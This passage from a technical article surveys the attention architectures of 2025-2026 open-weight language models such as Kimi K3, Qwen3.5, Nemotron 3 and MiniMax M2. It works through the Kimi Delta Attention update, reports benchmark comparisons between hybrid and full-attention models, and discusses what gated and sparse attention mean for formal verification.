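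## What large language models of 2025 and 2026 use

The lower bounds for linear attention imply little about ordinary text lengths, so deployed language models are better evidence of how much softmax a capable model needs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the attention designs of their leading models, so this evidence comes from models with publicly downloadable weights. Several of the largest use gated forms of linear attention instead of softmax in most layers, which saves memory and time on long texts.

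### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a gated form of linear attention, and 24 use full softmax attention. The softmax layers are every fourth layer up to the 92nd, plus the last one, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

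Plain linear attention adds every new key and value to its state and never removes anything. KDA corrects the state instead, as *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another model that uses it, explains. For each new token, a KDA head does the following:

1. It multiplies each row of the state by a decay gate, a number between 0 and 1 that it computes from the token.
2. It looks up the value that the state now holds for the token's key.
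3. It subtracts this from the token's own value.
4. It writes the difference into the state, scaled by a write strength β between 0 and 1.

If *D* is the diagonal matrix of decay gates and the key has length 1, the new state is

$$S_n = D_n S_{n-1} + \beta_n\, k_n \bigl(v_n - (D_n S_{n-1})^{\top} k_n\bigr)^{\top}$$

Suppose the state is (4, 2), so it holds the value 4 for the key (1, 0) and the value 2 for the key (0, 1). A new token has the key (1, 0), the value 6, decay gates of 1 and 0.5, and a write strength of 0.5. The decay changes the state to (4, 1). The stored value for the token's key is 4, which is 2 less than the new value, so the head adds half the difference and gets (5, 1). Plain linear attention, which has no decay, would have added the full 6 to the original state and ended with (10, 2).

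Gated DeltaNet, an earlier design, works the same way but has only one decay gate per head. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that switching from Gated DeltaNet to KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points.

The state still has a fixed size. In Kimi Linear, K3's smaller predecessor, each KDA head has a state of 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. An ordinary softmax head with keys and values of the same length stores that many numbers after 64 tokens. Softmax layers keep a separate entry for every token, so they can look up details that the KDA layers have overwritten or let fade.

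K3 also compresses these entries. Each softmax layer stores one vector of 512 numbers per token, from which it reconstructs the keys and values of all its heads. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calculates from the published configuration that the stored vectors take up 22.9 GiB for a million-token text. If all 93 layers stored such vectors, the total would be about 89 GiB.

Experiments suggest that long-range recall in hybrid models depends on the softmax layers. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hybrids on worked solutions to mathematical problems, then tested whether they could find a fact hidden in a long text. After fine-tuning, a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy at 256,000 tokens fell from 67.2% to 9.4%. In a 5-billion-parameter model, restoring only the softmax layers' query and key matrices to their values before fine-tuning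 raised accuracy on another version of the test from 65.4% to 76.4%. These hybrids were converted from ordinary transformers, so models trained as hybrids from the start, like K3, may lose less recall when fine-tuned.

### Other mixtures

The ratio of recurrent layers (those with a fixed-size state) to softmax layers varies between models. An overview by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the counts for Qwen3.5, Ling 2.5 and Nemotron 3, and Xiaomi's *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* gives those for MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

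| Model | Recurrent layers | Softmax layers |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 69 KDA | 24 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 Mamba-2 | 6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40 Mamba-2 | 8 |
| Ling 2.5 | 7 Lightning Attention for each softmax layer | 1 in 8 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | None | 10 full, 60 limited to a window of 128 tokens |
| MiniMax M2 | None | 62 |

Lightning Attention and Mamba-2 let the state decay but do not correct it. Lightning Attention uses a fixed decay for each head, whereas Mamba-2 computes the decay from the input.

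Some models still use softmax attention in every layer. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) describes a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters that keep the established transformer architecture.

Moonshot acknowledged at launch that K3 trailed the best closed models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (Kimi, 2026). K3 still had the highest score of the six models listed on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, with 74.7 to Claude Fable 5's 70.0. A model can therefore perform well on long documents when about three quarters of its layers have no softmax. But as Raschka warns, such models also differ in their training data, numerical precision and much else, so these scores cannot isolate the effect of attention.

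### A matched comparison at 48 billion parameters

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison of three models trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. Each has 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. One model uses full attention in every layer, and the other two use three layers of either Gated DeltaNet or KDA for each full-attention layer. The first two rows show scores before instruction tuning, and the others show scores from tests with texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

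| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | KDA hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| RULER, retrieval from long texts | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| LongBench v2, questions on long texts | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Average of eight long-text scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Before instruction tuning, the KDA hybrid scored higher than full attention on 13 of 14 benchmarks and tied on the other. Full attention did better on two of 12 benchmarks after instruction tuning and on three of the eight long-text scores. These results, from the paper's tables, contradict the claim in its abstract that the hybrid did better on all evaluated tasks.

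The advantage on long texts also depends on how the softmax layers represent position. In the KDA hybrid in the table, these layers have no position encoding, because the decay in the KDA layers already carries information about order. When they used rotary encoding instead, the hybrid's long-text average was 51.8, slightly below that of full attention.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also varied the ratio of KDA to full-attention layers in a smaller, 16-layer model. Validation perplexity was 5.77 with full attention in every layer, 5.66 with one KDA layer per full-attention layer, 5.65 with three, 5.70 with seven and 5.82 with fifteen. The last model has only one full-attention layer, yet its perplexity is less than 1% higher than the full-attention model's. But they trained these models on texts of 4,096 tokens, where long-range recall matters less, and the comparison does not include a model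 without softmax.

The researchers did train very small models made only of recurrent layers, on artificial tasks such as reversing a sequence and looking up values by key. KDA was the most accurate on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, while Mamba-2 failed every task. The correction step therefore seems to recover some of the precise recall that simpler linear attention lacks, but they still consider retrieval from long texts the main weakness of purely linear models.

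At a million tokens, the 48-billion-parameter hybrid processed its input 2.9 times as fast as the full-attention model and generated text up to six times as fast. Up to 16,000 tokens, the two models processed input at about the same speed.

K3 is 58 times as large as these models, and Moonshot has not published a matched full-attention version of it. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 uses training computation about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, but that figure includes the effects of several other changes to the architecture and training besides KDA.

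### Why MiniMax M2 kept full attention

MiniMax, another Chinese company, made the opposite decision. Its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, mixed Lightning Attention with full attention. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that such hybrids appeared to match full attention on standard benchmarks but were clearly worse at complex multi-step reasoning in larger models. MiniMax M2, which has 230 billion parameters, therefore uses full attention in all 62 layers.

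Before settling on this design, MiniMax tested hybrids in which some layers use a sliding window, so each token in those layers attends only to nearby tokens. At 32,000 tokens, the hybrid and the full-attention model both scored 99 on two RULER tasks. At 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 and the hybrid 72 on finding the most common words in a text. On a task with several lookups, full attention scored 99 and the hybrid 93.

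Raschka points out in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that results elsewhere were mixed. The sliding-window model did better on an instruction-following test and two agent evaluations, while full attention did better on science questions and most of the coding tests he lists.

This experiment tests how many layers need access to distant tokens, not whether a model needs softmax, since sliding-window layers use softmax too. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, reports a different result. It finds that sliding-window hybrids match or beat full attention if each head has a learned sink bias, an extra term in softmax's denominator that lets the head give little attention to any token. MiniMax had also tried adding sink tokens, so the sink may not explain the whole disagreement.

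The problems with Lightning Attention are more relevant, but they concern a simpler design than KDA, with a fixed decay and no correction step.

MiniMax also had engineering reasons, which it sets out in MiniMax's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*:

- Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding, so storing its state in fewer bits is riskier.
- Prefix caching, which reuses earlier work when two requests begin with the same text, is harder. With softmax, a server can keep the entries for the shared part and drop the rest. A recurrent state mixes all the tokens together, so the server must have saved a copy at the right point.
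- Speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens for the model to check, has the same problem, because rejecting a draft means returning to an earlier state.

MiniMax said all three appeared solvable. For K3, Moonshot developed a form of prefix caching that works with KDA, and reports that over 90% of the input in coding work comes from the cache.

### Sparse softmax

MiniMax has since moved away from full attention. Its next major model, M3, uses MiniMax Sparse Attention and accepts up to a million tokens. The serving software vLLM can run it with both prefix caching and speculative decoding. In December 2026, the company introduced MiniMax M4, which has 2.74 trillion parameters and the same token limit.

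Moonshot made a similar change in Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026. The 69 KDA layers remain, but the other 24 now use DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that a small trained component in these layers, called an indexer, chooses up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query, and that softmax applies only to those. In a million-token text, that is about 0.2% of the positions. Each of these layers must still store every token because a later query may select any of them, so the method mainly saves computation.

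When K3.1 Pro became available in October, it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A model therefore seems able to perform near the frontier without softmax over the whole text. It may still need softmax over a selected part of the text, since K3.1 Pro uses this in a quarter of its layers.

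### What the gates mean for verification

Lightning Attention is the easiest of these recurrent layers to analyse. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives its update as

$$S_n = \gamma S_{n-1} + v_n k_n^{\top}$$

where γ is a fixed number for each head. Multiplying by a constant leaves the output a cubic polynomial, so a complete verification algorithm exists for this basic form, as it does for linear attention without a denominator.

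Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and KDA compute their decay gates from the input using exponentials. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, K3's gate puts a sigmoid inside an exponential, which keeps its value between *e*⁻⁵ (about 0.007) and 1. These exponentials remove linear attention's theoretical advantage, because whether a complete verification algorithm exists again depends on Tarski's exponential function problem, as it does for softmax.

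The number of exponentials may not fall either. For a 20-token prompt, a softmax head computes 210 of them, one for each pair of tokens, including each token paired with itself. A KDA head in Kimi Linear has 128 decay gates per token, or 2,560 in total. Softmax needs more only when the text is longer than 255 tokens.

An early token's contribution is also multiplied by the decay gate of every later token before it reaches the output. If a verifier can only bound each gate between 0.99 and 0.999, the share that remains after 100 tokens could be anywhere from 37% to 90%.

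KDA's correction step adds further products because it uses each new key twice, first to look up the old value and then to write the new one. Even with constant gates and no normalisation, the output for *n* tokens would be a polynomial of degree 2*n* + 1. For 1,000 tokens, the degree would be 2,001, compared with 3 without the correction step. In practice, KDA also divides each key by its length, normalises the head's output and multiplies it by a sigmoid gate, so a verifier must also bound divisions and square roots.

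For a given token, neither the decay nor the correction can increase the distance between two states, which could help a verifier. In the example above, a state of (5, 3) instead of (4, 2) would become (5.5, 1.5) instead of (5, 1), so the difference in each entry shrinks from 1 to 0.5. An error in the bound on an old state therefore does not grow as the head processes more tokens, although uncertainty about each new token adds new error.

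A fixed-size state also suits proofs by induction, which can cover inputs of every length. Suppose each step multiplies a state entry by 0.9 and then adds a number between −1 and 1 that depends on the token. If the entry starts between −10 and 10, it stays there, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. Model checkers such as Kind2, which Jiang and colleagues used for C-RASP programs, also use induction. The example here bounds only the entry's magnitude, and a proof that the model answers correctly would need a much more detailed description of what the state contains.

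None of the certificates described in earlier sections covers a gated recurrent layer. A verifier for a hybrid model would have to handle both these layers and the softmax layers.

Sparse selection creates another difficulty, because the output can jump when the indexer selects different tokens. Suppose the indexer can select only two of the three tokens in the running example. Softmax over the first and second gives an output of 3.24, and softmax over the first and third gives 2.92. A tiny change in the indexer's scores can switch the output from one value to the other, so such a layer has no finite Lipschitz constant, even when the tokens have bounded size. A verifier must prove that the selection stays the same for every allowed input, or check each possible selection.
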